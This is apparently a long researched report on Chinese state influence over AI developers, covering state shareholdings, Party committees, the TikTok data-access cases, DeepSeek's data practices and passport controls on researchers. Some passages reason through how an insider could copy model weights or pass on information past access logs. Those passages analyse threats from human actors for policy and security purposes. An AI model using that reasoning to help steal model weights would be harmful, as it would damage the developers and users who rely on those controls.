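Ordinary state investment is more common than golden shares and harder to see. A government body rarely buys shares in an AI company directly. Instead, it puts money into a fund, which may buy the shares itself or invest through other funds.

WireScreen traces these chains back to their origins and calculates what it calls look-through ownership. If a venture fund owns 10% of a company and a city finance bureau supplied 30% of the fund's money, the bureau's look-through holding is 30% of 10%, or 3%. That figure measures the bureau's economic interest rather than its voting power, since the fund's manager normally votes the whole 10%.

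WireScreen published its figures as of 6 August 2026:

| Developer | State holding | Basis of the figure | Who controls the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot | 18.1%, spread across 18 government bodies | WireScreen's calculation from company registrations | Founder Yang Zhilin holds 51.8% of the Beijing company |
| Zhipu | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Listing prospectus, as WireScreen reports it | Eight shareholders acting together hold 30.2% |
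| DeepSeek | 0.28%, held by a national AI fund | WireScreen's calculation; voting terms from press reports | Founder Liang Wenfeng, with an 81.6% economic interest |
| StepFun | No percentage; Shanghai state investors joined in January 2026 | Share register awaiting an update | No current figure |
| MiniMax | No percentage given | Records of the listed group | Founder Yan Junjie, who had 72.1% of the votes when it listed |

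Moonshot has the largest figure, but none of the eighteen government bodies is among the thirteen shareholders on its register. The national pension fund accounts for 7.4% and Shenzhen's finance bureau for 2.7%, while thirteen of the eighteen hold 0.6% or less each. A pension fund that invests in Moonshot through a venture fund is probably interested in returns and is unlikely to receive Moonshot's board papers. Still, many public bodies gain if Moonshot succeeds.

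Most of these figures come from one commercial database, WireScreen, and are best treated with caution. WireScreen has an interest in finding hidden state ownership because its customers pay it to look for it. The 18.1% figure for Moonshot is best treated as an estimate until someone independent repeats the calculation, which anyone with access to the Chinese company registry could do. It also covers only Moonshot's Beijing company, not the whole group, whose foreign holding company files nothing in China. Moonshot was reportedly restructuring before a Hong Kong listing, so its ownership may change.

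Zhipu's figures are more reliable because they come from a prospectus, where false statements have legal consequences. They are also lower than its reputation for strong government backing might suggest. A developer can receive public contracts, research money and political support without the state owning much of it. Tsinghua may learn more through the founders' personal ties to the university than through its 3.5% stake.

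The national AI fund, a state investor, has a tiny stake in DeepSeek but was the only outside investor to receive a vote under the reported terms of a June 2026 funding round. Companies such as Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the retailer JD received non-voting shares and agreed not to sell them for five years. The fund's vote gives it no power to direct DeepSeek, because the founder, Liang Wenfeng, could easily outvote it. The vote may instead be useful because it formally recognises the fund as a shareholder. Article 209 of the Company Law requires a limited company to send each shareholder its financial report, which could show how much DeepSeek spends on computing but reveals little about its models.

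That investment is separate from any screening by officials of other potential investors in DeepSeek. It also differs from a golden share, since WireScreen does not mention a board seat or a veto. A 0.28% stake with one ordinary vote gives much less power than a 1% stake with a right to block decisions.

The state may hold shares in StepFun and MiniMax even though no figure is given for them. StepFun changed its legal form in April 2026, and WireScreen is waiting for the new register. The state investors that joined in January included the insurer China Life and Pudong Venture Capital.

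### What each position provides

The rules and the documented cases suggest roughly the following. Company practice may depart from it, particularly where one person holds several posts.

| Position | Board or management papers | Hiring | Veto | Access to systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Party secretary with no management job | Not by right | Can recommend people | No | None from the Party post |
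| Party secretary who is also an executive | Yes, through the executive job | Often, especially with a human resources post | Only what the executive job allows | Whatever the job requires |
| Director appointed under a golden share | Yes, for that subsidiary | May vote on senior appointments | If the agreement provides one | None from the board seat |
| Small shareholder with a vote | Financial reports and shareholder votes | No | No | None |
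| Government body behind a venture fund | Usually none | No | No | None |

Neither the Company Law nor the Party constitution's rules for company organisations give a Party secretary access to a company's model weights. The constitution lists many tasks for these organisations, from political study to recruiting members, but none involves the company's technical systems. Under role-based permissions, a secretary from the communications department should be unable to open a model checkpoint.

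That is a strong argument against the claim that every Party secretary can log in and copy files, but a weaker one against the claim that secretaries don't need to. Party members must accept Party discipline, and Article 34 of the Party constitution makes the branch directly responsible for managing and overseeing them. A secretary could ask an engineer who belongs to the Party to explain what the laboratory has built, or to copy it. The engineer might agree out of conviction or in the hope of promotion. Refusal could bring a warning or even expulsion from the Party, and that record could follow the engineer into a later job at a university or state-owned company.

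The more Party members a company employs, the more people the secretary could approach. If ten engineers could reach a company's unreleased weights, and Party members were spread evenly through the staff, the chance that at least one of the ten was a member would be about 96% at a company with CVTE's share of members and about 36% at one with NetEase's. The real odds could differ a lot, because members may cluster in administrative departments or among graduates of elite universities.

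Even a willing engineer would face the company's approval rules and access logs. Party rules also do not clearly support an order to steal company files, since the Party constitution forbids punishing a member in ways that break state law. An engineer could object that the theft is illegal. Few people would want to try that defence against their own Party branch, but a branch secretary might hesitate to put the request in writing.

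A loyal employee can therefore pass on information more easily than files. Telling the party secretary over lunch that the next model is very good at breaking into computers requires no password and leaves no record. An MSS officer who heard about the model could then make a formal request to management.

### Alignment without instructions

Officials may need even less from people inside companies if the companies try to anticipate what the state wants. Nye and Sun (2026), in *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment*, argue that private technology firms now match their plans to state priorities before anyone tells them to. Nye and Sun attribute this to the crackdown that began in 2020, in which regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan and the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion.

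Companies also depend on the state for resources. In 2025 Shanghai offered 6 billion yuan in vouchers for computing power and 3 billion for the use of models, and Shenzhen gave almost 200 million yuan in vouchers to more than 40 AI and robotics firms. The CAC and other regulators also put pressure on companies by summoning them to formal interviews. Von Carnap counts 11,159 such interviews in 2024, up from 8,608 in 2022.

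Nye and Sun's main examples are AI developers. Zhipu trained its GLM-5 model on 100,000 Huawei chips, which suited Beijing's wish to do without American ones. DeepSeek gave Huawei and the chipmaker Cambricon early access to V4, and it published its models under a licence more generous than any policy required. DeepSeek had also funded its research from the profits of its founder's hedge fund, which Nye and Sun interpret as a way to keep out politically suspect money.

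The cases are real, but most also have an ordinary commercial explanation. The United States put Zhipu on an export blacklist in January 2025, so Huawei's chips may have been the best it could get. Releasing its models for free won DeepSeek users around the world. Three months after Nye and Sun wrote, DeepSeek was reportedly taking money from several large companies, which suggests that it had stayed independent at least partly because it didn't need the money. Nye and Sun offer no measurement that would separate political caution from good business, and their claim that political alignment now comes before profit goes further than their evidence.

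A more convincing case is the later decision by Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot to weaken their models' hacking abilities while the export ban was still a proposal. Moonshot lost some performance as a result. The companies acted before any order, but a public draft had already given them a clear signal.

Secretly handing over a model would go much further than this behaviour. A company that buys Chinese chips or supports an official campaign gets public credit, and its rivals can see what the state rewards. Handing a checkpoint to an intelligence agency would earn credit only with the few officials who knew, and would put the company's foreign business at risk if it became known. Some executives might respond to the same fear of the state by not disclosing such a model, to avoid a request for it.

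A chief executive who expected questions about an unusually capable model might decide it is safer to tell a ministry contact about the model before release, without involving a Party secretary or state director. Nye and Sun describe no such conversation, and it would not appear in the company's logs, filings or share register.

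## ByteDance and TikTok

Most of what outsiders know about access inside a Chinese AI developer comes from the case of ByteDance. The company makes the Doubao models, but it attracted scrutiny as the owner of TikTok, which has about 170 million users in the United States. TikTok told Americans that it stored their data in the United States, with backups in Singapore. When staff in Beijing accessed that data, foreign reporters, regulators and judges had reason to investigate and sometimes the power to do so.

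ByteDance staff in China opened foreign users' records, and the company has admitted some of this. The claim that a Communist Party committee had special access comes from a former executive whom a judge found to have committed perjury. Neither the American courts nor the Irish regulator that fined TikTok found that Chinese officials had obtained users' data.

### The leaked recordings

On 17 June 2022 Emily Baker-White of BuzzFeed News reported on leaked audio from more than 80 internal TikTok meetings. In the recordings, nine employees made 14 statements indicating that engineers in China could access Americans' non-public data between September 2021 and January 2022. One director called a Beijing engineer a "Master Admin" with access to everything. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the record* (2023), from a hearing on TikTok, reprints the story in full.

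Eight employees also said that American staff sometimes had to ask colleagues in China how US data was flowing, because they lacked the permission or the knowledge to find out themselves. In October 2021 a TikTok executive had told the Senate under oath that a US-based security team decided who got access. The team may have had that formal authority even though the people who understood the systems were in Beijing.

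The recordings contain less evidence of why staff opened the data. According to BuzzFeed, the vast majority of cases were part of Project Texas, the company's own effort to cut off access from China, because engineers had to trace the data flows before they could close them. TikTok has said it never shared user data with the Chinese government and would refuse if asked. BuzzFeed's story describes no recording in which anyone mentions a request from an official.

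A consultant helping with the project said almost all the internal tools seemed to have "some backdoor" to user data. The tools were for tasks such as content moderation, advertising revenue and data visualisation, so the consultant was probably describing ordinary software that showed user records to far more staff than anyone had planned, rather than spying. In four recordings, employees responsible for a tool could not work out what parts of it did.

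### The audit team and the journalists

In October 2022, Baker-White, by then at Forbes, reported that a Beijing-led ByteDance team had planned to use TikTok to monitor the location of specific American citizens. ByteDance investigated, and in December it admitted that staff had looked up journalists' data.

The staff worked on internal audit and had been looking over the summer for the source of leaks to the press. According to company memos described by Fortune (2022), they accessed some journalists' TikTok accounts and took their IP addresses, which give a rough location, to see whether the journalists had been in contact with TikTok employees. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that the staff were in the United States and China.

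ByteDance named two of the targets, Baker-White and Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times, but would not identify the other users affected, according to the Star Tribune's *ByteDance inquiry finds employees obtained data of U.S. TikTok users*. Forbes said the team had targeted two more of its reporters. ByteDance replied that its investigation had not established this and that it would recheck the raw data.

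Rappler reported that ByteDance fired Chris Lepitak, its chief internal auditor, and that Song Ye, the China-based executive above him, resigned. Song had reported directly to ByteDance's chief executive. ByteDance told AFP that the initiative was "misguided" and that none of the staff it found to be involved still worked there (Hong Kong Free Press, 2022).

ByteDance's admission is the strongest evidence in this case because it went against the company's interests. It shows that employees misused their access for the company's purposes, but the published accounts give no indication that they acted for the state.

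It also shows how a company's controls can fail from within. Internal audit staff can open records that most employees cannot, because they investigate misconduct. In the months before, Lepitak argued that his department should also take over digital forensics and insider risk from TikTok's American security chief, Roland Cloutier, according to sources quoted by Forbes. Those teams would normally catch an employee looking up users without a good reason. Forbes also found that the department kept some investigations secret from employees' managers and human resources.

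Cloutier's job had included reducing access from China. The audit department investigated him several times over claims that he steered contracts to friends, and some colleagues thought the investigations were pretexts for removing him. Forbes saw nothing that settled whether the claims were true. The audit department would have been as well placed as any to help an intelligence officer look someone up discreetly.

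### Yintao Yu's lawsuit

Yintao Yu, who became head of engineering in ByteDance's American offices in 2017, sued the company in California in May 2023 for wrongful dismissal. Fortune (2023) reported his claims that ByteDance had copied creators' videos from rival platforms without permission and that a senior vice-president had dismissed his objections. Yu also claimed that a Party committee inside the company had special access to user data. ByteDance denied this.

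ByteDance has a Party committee, and the state holds a special management share in one of its subsidiaries. In a September 2020 filing, quoted by the Heritage Foundation in the House file, the US Justice Department said the Party exercised influence through the committee. None of this shows that committee members could open a database. Yu's testimony was the main public evidence that they could, so his reliability mattered a great deal.

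The case centered on the narrower question of whether Yu had signed an agreement to settle disputes through arbitration, a private process outside the courts. ByteDance said he had, and accused him of perjury and inventing evidence after he denied it. On 15 November 2024, five days before a hearing on those accusations, Yu asked to drop his suit and go to arbitration (Bloomberg Law, *ByteDance Whistleblower Drops Suit on Eve of Sanctions Hearing*, 2024). At the hearing he invoked his right against self-incrimination when lawyers asked whether he had made up an anonymous source.

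In December 2024 Judge Susan Illston ruled that Yu had fabricated a key witness and lied in his deposition about signing important documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *ByteDance Whistleblower Abused Judicial Process, Faked Evidence* (2024). She dismissed his complaint as a penalty and gave ByteDance a default judgment on its counterclaims.

Yu appealed. On 30 April 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges dismissed the appeal as moot in *Yintao Yu v. Shuyi (Selene) Gao* (2026) because he had by then spent more than a year in arbitration, and they left Illston's order standing. Justice Elena Kagan gave him until 26 October 2026 to ask the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case, according to the docket entry *Yintao Yu, Applicant v. Shuyi (Selene) Gao, et al* (2026). Yu's lawyer maintains in Jenkins's *Application for an Extension of Time Nunc Pro Tunc* (2026) that Yu never signed the arbitration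 agreement.

No judge ruled on the Party committee claim. Illston's findings concern a witness and some signatures, so they do not prove the claim false, but they leave it without a credible witness. Yu's account therefore deserves almost no weight. The arbitration is unlikely to change that, since arbitrators seldom publish evidence.

### The Irish decision

The most thorough official examination was by the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC). It leads enforcement of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, against TikTok because the company's European arm is based in Ireland. The DPC began its inquiry in September 2021. On 2 May 2025 it announced fines totalling €530 million and explained its reasons in a statement (Irish Data Protection Commission, 2025).

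TikTok stored European users' data in the United States and Singapore, and staff in China accessed it remotely. Ireland's Data Protection Commission treated this as a transfer of data to China. *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025), a note by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, calls the case the first transfer case concerning China and the first about remote access rather than storage.

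European law allows such a transfer if the European Commission has certified the other country's protections as adequate. The Commission has not done so for China, so TikTok had to verify, guarantee and demonstrate that the data would have protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU. TikTok relied on standard contract terms and some extra safeguards. A contract between two ByteDance companies cannot bind the MSS, so the DPC asked what Chinese law would let the authorities do.

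In its own assessment of Chinese law, which it had given the DPC, TikTok explained how parts of that law ruled out a finding of equivalence. It identified China's laws on terrorism, counter-espionage, cybersecurity and national intelligence as differing materially from EU standards, but argued that remote access fell outside these laws. The DPC found that TikTok had never properly assessed how well data would be protected when staff processed it in China, and so could not have chosen adequate safeguards.

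TikTok's assessment is one of the most useful documents in the debate over Chinese law because it contains a concession that helped the case against the company. When a European regulator made TikTok set out its own view, TikTok conceded that several Chinese laws fell short of European standards. Huawei's lawyers, by contrast, had told American regulators that the law was narrow.

The DPC fined TikTok €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for failing to tell users about them. TikTok's 2021 privacy policy did not name China or mention that staff there could open data stored elsewhere. A new policy in December 2022 did both, and the DPC accepted it.

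The fine did not require proof that a Chinese official had seen any records. The law required TikTok to show that the data was safe, and it failed to do so. The fine is therefore strong evidence that staff in China had access and that the company had not dealt with the legal risk, but it is not evidence that anyone handed data to the Chinese state.

### Data on servers in China

Throughout the inquiry, TikTok told the DPC that it did not store European users' data on servers in China. In April 2025 it told the regulator that this was wrong. It had discovered in February that a limited amount had been stored there, and it said it had since deleted the data.

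ByteDance had some warning that this could happen. In late 2021 its audit and risk department interviewed about 90 employees for a fraud risk assessment, which Forbes later obtained. An employee familiar with data retention said it was "impossible" to keep sensitive data from ending up improperly on servers in China. The assessment also said the company often could not verify what it told government agencies. ByteDance dismissed the document as outdated, largely inaccurate and never presented outside one department. TikTok's correction in 2025 suggests that the assessment was right on this point.

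The correction does not mean that TikTok lied to the DPC, because a company that copies data between thousands of systems may not know where all the copies are. This makes little difference to users, since the Chinese police can easily obtain data on a server in China whether or not TikTok's managers know it is there.

The DPC ordered TikTok to comply within six months of the end of the appeal period or stop the transfers. The Irish Times (2025) reported that TikTok would appeal and had warned of far-reaching consequences for other companies. In July 2025 the DPC opened a second inquiry, into the storage of European data in China.

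### What data separation could prevent

TikTok responded to these concerns with two engineering projects. Under Project Texas, it planned to hold Americans' protected data, such as phone numbers and birthdays, in a Texas data centre run by Oracle, the American software company. Only certain US-based employees would have access. Project Clover keeps Europeans' data in a separate protected environment, where NCC Group, a British security firm, checks the controls and monitors data flows.

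Barriers like these can stop casual access. An engineer in Beijing without an approved account could no longer look up an American's phone number, and repeated attempts would show in the logs. The barriers would also have made it harder for the audit team to search for leakers, if the team had been subject to them.

Project Texas's protections could not cover all user data, because TikTok needed much of it to run the product. Leaked recordings show that the project excluded whatever users made public, including videos, comments and profiles. TikTok planned to keep that data in its own Virginia data centre, where staff in Beijing might still be able to access it. A TikTok manager also announced in January 2022 that "unique IDs" would not count as protected data. It is unclear whether these identified accounts or devices, but either would help someone link one person's activity across records.

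TikTok's control of the software was a bigger gap. Its head of cyber defence said Oracle was supplying only "bare metal", the physical machines, while TikTok built the systems that ran on them. Whoever writes those systems largely decides who can log in. TikTok also created a separate American engineering team, and one member said it did not admit Chinese nationals. That rule might make it harder for the MSS to recruit team members. But the team reported to ByteDance's leadership in China, so an instruction from Beijing would still reach it.

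Outside inspection has a similar weakness, because inspectors can test the access routes that the company describes but have trouble finding ones it has forgotten. TikTok wrote in a 2024 court petition, quoted in Ballou's *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), that an entirely new team of engineers would need years to learn the code well enough to maintain it. Inspectors need to understand less than maintainers do, but a small team with limited access would still struggle.

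The DPC took Project Clover into account and still ordered TikTok to stop the transfers if it could not comply. The decision seems right, because the project reduced access from China without ending it.

### After the sale of TikTok's American business

The US government and TikTok never agreed on Project Texas, and in April 2024 Congress passed a law that banned the app unless ByteDance gave up its American operations. A joint venture took over those operations in January 2026. ByteDance kept a 19.9% stake, and Oracle, the Emirati investment firm MGX and the private equity firm Silver Lake took 15% each. ByteDance also kept the recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the venture, which retrains it on American users' data.

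In a motion that Ballou filed on 30 March 2026 for people challenging the deal, an unnamed former employee claims that the separation is largely a fiction. The former employee says the venture's data scientists are inexperienced and rely on ByteDance staff, some in China, to write the queries that search American data. By this account, the results often go back to ByteDance for testing and debugging, so its staff still receive aggregated data, meaning totals and patterns across many users. According to the motion, the two companies also share software and AI models.

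The claims are plausible and match the pattern in the 2022 recordings, but nobody has tested them. The former employee lost his job in the reorganisation and says the sale reduced the value of his ByteDance shares, so he has personal reasons to attack the deal. The motion also misstates or exaggerates at least one older fact. It describes ByteDance staff using GPS locations to track journalists, but press accounts of the company's own emails mention IP addresses. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* lists the case as ongoing.

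### What American courts accepted

TikTok challenged the 2024 law, but the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld it that December, and the Supreme Court agreed in January 2025. Both courts had to decide whether the government's fears justified a restriction on speech, which is a different question from whether China had already taken anyone's data.

Passages quoted in the motion show what the two courts relied on. The Supreme Court accepted that China had spent years assembling large datasets, especially on Americans, to support its intelligence work. It also accepted that Chinese law requires ByteDance to assist that work and to ensure that the government can access private data the company holds. The D.C. Circuit accepted that TikTok would try to comply if Beijing asked it to manipulate content in the United States.

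The Supreme Court reasoned that the government could act even if China had not yet used ByteDance to reach Americans' data, because it was reasonable to infer that China might. The Court said it had not relied on the classified evidence the government had filed. It based its public reasoning on Chinese law, China's record of data theft and the amount of data TikTok collects. The government may have stronger evidence that outsiders cannot assess because it is not public.

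The clearest account of a Chinese official request to TikTok concerns propaganda. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wanted to ban the app, writes that TikTok confirmed in 2020 that the Chinese government had asked for an unlabelled account to show China's best side. If so, officials were willing to ask the company for favours abroad, which makes a request for data somewhat more plausible. But asking for a propaganda account is different from asking for data, and far less damaging for TikTok to disclose.

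### How each fact came out

| Claim | How it became public | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers in China could open Americans' private data in 2021 and 2022 | Leaked recordings | Well documented |
| Audit staff looked up journalists' IP addresses | Press reports, then the company's own inquiry | Admitted by ByteDance |
| Staff in China opened Europeans' data remotely | Privacy policy of December 2022 and the Irish inquiry | Found by a regulator |
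| Some European data sat on servers in China | TikTok's correction to the Irish regulator | Admitted by TikTok |
| ByteDance staff still receive aggregated American data | A former employee's claims in court | Alleged |
| A Party committee had special access | Yu's lawsuit | Alleged by a discredited witness |
| Chinese officials requested or received TikTok data | No known disclosure | Unproven; TikTok denies any handover |

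The disclosures came from a leak to an American reporter, foreign court cases and a European regulator with the power to demand answers. The admissions also came under outside pressure. Doubao's service in China faces no such pressure, because its users cannot turn to the Irish regulator and Chinese reporters would take a serious risk by publishing such leaked audio.

Employee access is also much easier to uncover than a state request. Hundreds of people at TikTok could see that colleagues in Beijing had accounts, and some of them talked. A request from the MSS might involve four or five people, all bound to secrecy by the National Intelligence Law. The lack of a documented request at ByteDance is therefore only weak evidence that none was made.

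### From user records to AI models

Several of these lessons apply to model weights. As with user records, storing a checkpoint in Singapore would not stop an engineer in Beijing with the right permissions from copying it. As in the audit scandal, an AI laboratory's security staff would have broad access, which they could use to reach a checkpoint. If TikTok could lose track of European data during a formal inquiry, a laboratory that saves checkpoints every few hours could easily lose track of one.

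The proven access at TikTok is nevertheless weak evidence of how easily an employee could take a model unnoticed. Someone can learn a user's phone number by opening a record on a screen, but stealing a model requires copying its weights, which often take up hundreds of gigabytes. A company that monitors large transfers is much more likely to notice that copying than to spot one suspicious lookup among thousands of ordinary ones.

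Separation by country also makes little sense for model weights. TikTok could keep Americans' records away from Beijing because each record belongs to a particular user. A model's weights are a single asset that the company needs wherever it trains or runs the model, which for a Chinese developer is usually China. The same problem arises on a small scale in the 2026 joint venture, which can retrain the recommendation algorithm on American data while ByteDance keeps the original.

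Model weights also have weaker legal protection than personal data. European users have rights over their personal data, and the GDPR let the DPC fine TikTok without proving that anyone had misused that data. Nobody outside a company has comparable rights over its weights. If a laboratory gave the MSS a checkpoint that contained no personal data, the DPC would probably have no case, and foreign customers might never learn of the transfer. The nearest equivalent would be a customer contract limiting who could access the model, but the customer would have to trust the developer to report a breach.

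## DeepSeek and the controls on staff, investors and exports

DeepSeek keeps users' records in China, as its privacy policy states, whereas reporters and regulators had to work out whether ByteDance staff in Beijing could open records held abroad. Chinese officials have also intervened at DeepSeek unusually openly. According to press reports, provincial officials vet its prospective investors, and its researchers have had to surrender their passports. In October 2026 two ministries proposed export controls that could cover its future models.

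### Where users' records go

DeepSeek launched in Europe with a privacy policy dated 5 December 2024 that did not mention where the company stored data. In February 2025 it added a section telling European users that its servers were in China. Since December 2025 it has told users worldwide that it collects, processes and stores their personal data in China. Christakis traces these versions in *DeepSeek and the China data question* and argues that European regulators partly misread the legal position.

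The Irish regulator fined TikTok under the EU's rules on data transfers, which apply when a company sends personal data to another company or office outside the EU. A European who types a question into DeepSeek's chatbot gives the data directly to the Chinese company. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, say the transfer rules don't apply in an almost identical example. DeepSeek still has to obey the rest of the GDPR, including its security requirements. But if Christakis is right, DeepSeek probably has no duty to assess Chinese law, the duty that led to TikTok's most revealing admission.

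Italy's data protection authority banned the chatbot within 72 hours, too quickly to have inspected any servers. DeepSeek at first claimed that EU law did not apply to it, and every European authority that considered the claim rejected it. The company did not appoint an EU representative until late May 2025, after Greece took enforcement action. In June the Berlin data protection commissioner announced that DeepSeek was sending personal data to processors in China and asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores. Both declined. Italy's ban was still in force a year after it began, and DeepSeek was still collecting Europeans' data.

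South Korea's regulator achieved more with DeepSeek, which acknowledged failures, suspended its service there and gave users a way to keep their data out of training. DeepSeek also stopped sending data to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, ByteDance's cloud company, and resumed the service within ten weeks. Christakis links this cooperation to the regulator's record, which includes ordering companies to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data.

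The recipient identified in the Korean case was another company, not a government office, but the police could have demanded the records from either company. None of the three regulators established that a Chinese official had obtained a user's records. There is strong evidence that the records are in China, but the claim that officials read them is based on what Chinese law permits.

DeepSeek's security was poor when its chatbot became famous. In January 2025 researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million lines of chat histories and secret access keys. DeepSeek probably had few controls on which employees could read the database, since it had left it open to strangers. Organisations that run DeepSeek's models on their own machines avoid these problems, because their conversations don't reach DeepSeek.

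### The link to China Mobile

In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on China published a report on DeepSeek. According to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*, the committee's main finding about data was that DeepSeek funnels Americans' records to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company. The company is China Mobile, a state-owned phone carrier that the US Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company.

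The committee relied on the cybersecurity firm Feroot Security, which found code in DeepSeek's web login page that connected to China Mobile. The committee conceded that nobody had confirmed how much data, if any, was sent this way. The code may have an ordinary purpose, since phone carriers often help websites verify users' numbers. The evidence therefore supports a link in the code but not the stronger claim in the committee's summary.

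The link would add little to what officials can already reach. DeepSeek stores the conversations in China, so the police can request them directly from the company under Article 35 of the Data Security Law. The link would matter more if China Mobile received data that DeepSeek did not keep, or received data without DeepSeek's knowledge, but the committee did not show either.

### Claims of help to the military

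US lawmakers have also accused DeepSeek of supporting China's armed forces. On 18 December 2025 nine Republican committee chairmen wrote to the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking him to add DeepSeek to the same list of Chinese military companies. They cited research by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, which found defence contracts with the army and other Chinese bodies worth tens of millions of yuan. Republic World's *US Lawmakers Urge War Department to List Chinese Tech Firms* (2025) describes the letter, based on an account in The Epoch Times.

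The lawmakers also cited an army procurement website that listed requests between April and October 2025 for tools based on DeepSeek's models. They added that Chinese police had built DeepSeek into video surveillance systems and software that compiles case files.

The procurement notices are good evidence that the army wanted DeepSeek's models but weak evidence that the company helped, because any contractor can download the published weights and build a military tool without telling DeepSeek. Criminals can do the same. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee in November 2026 cited public reports that whoever breached several South Korean banks that autumn had used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The use of its model does not imply that DeepSeek took part in the breaches.

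A contract naming DeepSeek as the supplier would be much stronger evidence. It would show engineers and officers working together, which could give the army access to unreleased models as well as published ones. The claim about contracts therefore matters most, but the public knows about it mainly through a letter from people who wanted DeepSeek on the list.

### Zhipu, the army and the MI5 alert

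The November 2026 report is mainly about why American companies use Chinese models. Over seven months, the two committees collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes twelve recommendations, including a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal systems.

The public text contains little about Zhipu's connection with the army. The annex on "Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force", the army's branch for network warfare, is less than a page long. The committees also received classified briefings and attached a classified annex. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this material concerns Zhipu, or whether it shows anything beyond ordinary procurement. It may include some of the best evidence, but readers have to take that on trust from lawmakers who are campaigning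 against Chinese models.

The committees also reported that an American AI developer had found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own. The developer judged it comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. This is a reason to worry about what the army could do with the model, but it is not evidence of an insider channel, because anyone, including the army, can download the weights.

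*Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reported in October 2026 that four of Zhipu's founders worked between 2018 and 2021 on a research project partly funded by the China General Technology Research Institute. On 30 September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, had warned universities and others that the institute had "very strong ties" to the MSS. According to MI5, the institute exists mainly to fund academic research that improves the MSS's ability to spy.

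The project cost 2.94 million yuan, and China's main public science foundation also contributed. The researchers aimed to analyse social media, detect events, map connections between people and build a knowledge base of "China-related key persons". One of the institute's engineers helped lead the work alongside a Zhipu founder. These facts come from a 78-page project report on a Chinese government website.

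The claim that the institute has ties to the MSS is based on MI5's word, and the Chinese embassy in London called the allegation baseless. Bloomberg found no clear sign of what the founders knew about their funder, and MI5 did not mention Zhipu. At worst, the researchers accepted a grant for work that interested an intelligence service, several years before their company had a model worth stealing. That relationship would make a later approach easier, because the people involved would already know one another.

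Zhipu did not answer Bloomberg's questions. In 2025 the United States restricted the company's access to American technology, alleging that it had helped China's military with AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision "lacked factual basis".

| Claim | Main public evidence | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek stores users' records in China | Its own privacy policy | Admitted |
| DeepSeek sent users' data to a ByteDance company | The South Korean case | Established; DeepSeek stopped the transfers |
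| DeepSeek's login page had code connected to China Mobile | A security firm's analysis | Credible, but nobody has confirmed what data it sent |
| Chinese military bodies wanted tools built on DeepSeek's models | Procurement notices cited by US lawmakers | Plausible, and possible without DeepSeek's help |
| DeepSeek itself holds military contracts | Think-tank research cited by US lawmakers | Alleged |
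| Zhipu helped the army with AI research | US government and congressional statements, some classified | Alleged; Zhipu disputes it |
| Zhipu's founders did research partly funded by an MSS-linked institute | Chinese project report and MI5 alert | Funding documented; the MSS link depends on MI5 |
| Officials obtained private records or unreleased weights from either company | None | Unproven |

### Passports

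The Information reported in March 2025, citing three people familiar with the company, that DeepSeek's executives had restricted foreign travel for some staff who worked on its models. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* adds that the affected staff had to surrender their passports. DeepSeek then had about 130 employees, and nobody has reported how many had to surrender their passports.

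That month, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. Officials feared that travellers might leak sensitive information, that American companies might acquire valuable technology, and that the United States might detain executives as diplomatic leverage.

By May 2026 the practice had spread beyond DeepSeek. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, relying on a Bloomberg report, reports that senior engineers and researchers at other private firms were told to hand their passports to their employers. The stated reason was that their work might expose them to state or commercial secrets. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot commented.

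It is unclear who ordered these restrictions. The Information attributed the original restriction to DeepSeek's executives, while The Decoder called its source unconfirmed. According to The Next Web, some employers present the rule as company policy and others as government guidance, and in practice the two are hard to separate. The stated reason points towards officials, because a company can decide what counts as a commercial secret but not what counts as a state secret. Several competitors have also adopted this unusual rule, which is more likely to reflect a common instruction than coincidence, although the firms could have copied DeepSeek.

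Whether officials asked for the passport rule affects what the state knows about these companies. Before an employer collects passports, someone has to decide which staff know enough to be kept in the country. A list of those staff would be a good guide to who can access the company's best models. If officials asked for the rule, they may also have asked for the list, though no report mentions this.

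The rule could also give officials influence over individual researchers, because an engineer who needs permission to attend a conference or visit a child abroad depends on whoever grants it. The Next Web describes the requirement as an informal exit ban without judicial review, so an engineer who is refused has no obvious way to appeal.

Taking passports is a poor way to protect model weights, which an employee could send abroad over the internet. It is better suited to protecting what researchers know, such as which training methods failed and why, and it makes them harder for foreign companies to hire. The Next Web expects the rule to become harder to enforce as it spreads from a few people at DeepSeek to perhaps several thousand across the industry.

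### Investors

It is clearer who imposed the controls on investors. Two other people told The Information that the government of Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek's parent company has its headquarters, had begun to screen potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person. Two people's accounts are thin support for such a specific claim, but the national government later did something similar in other cases.

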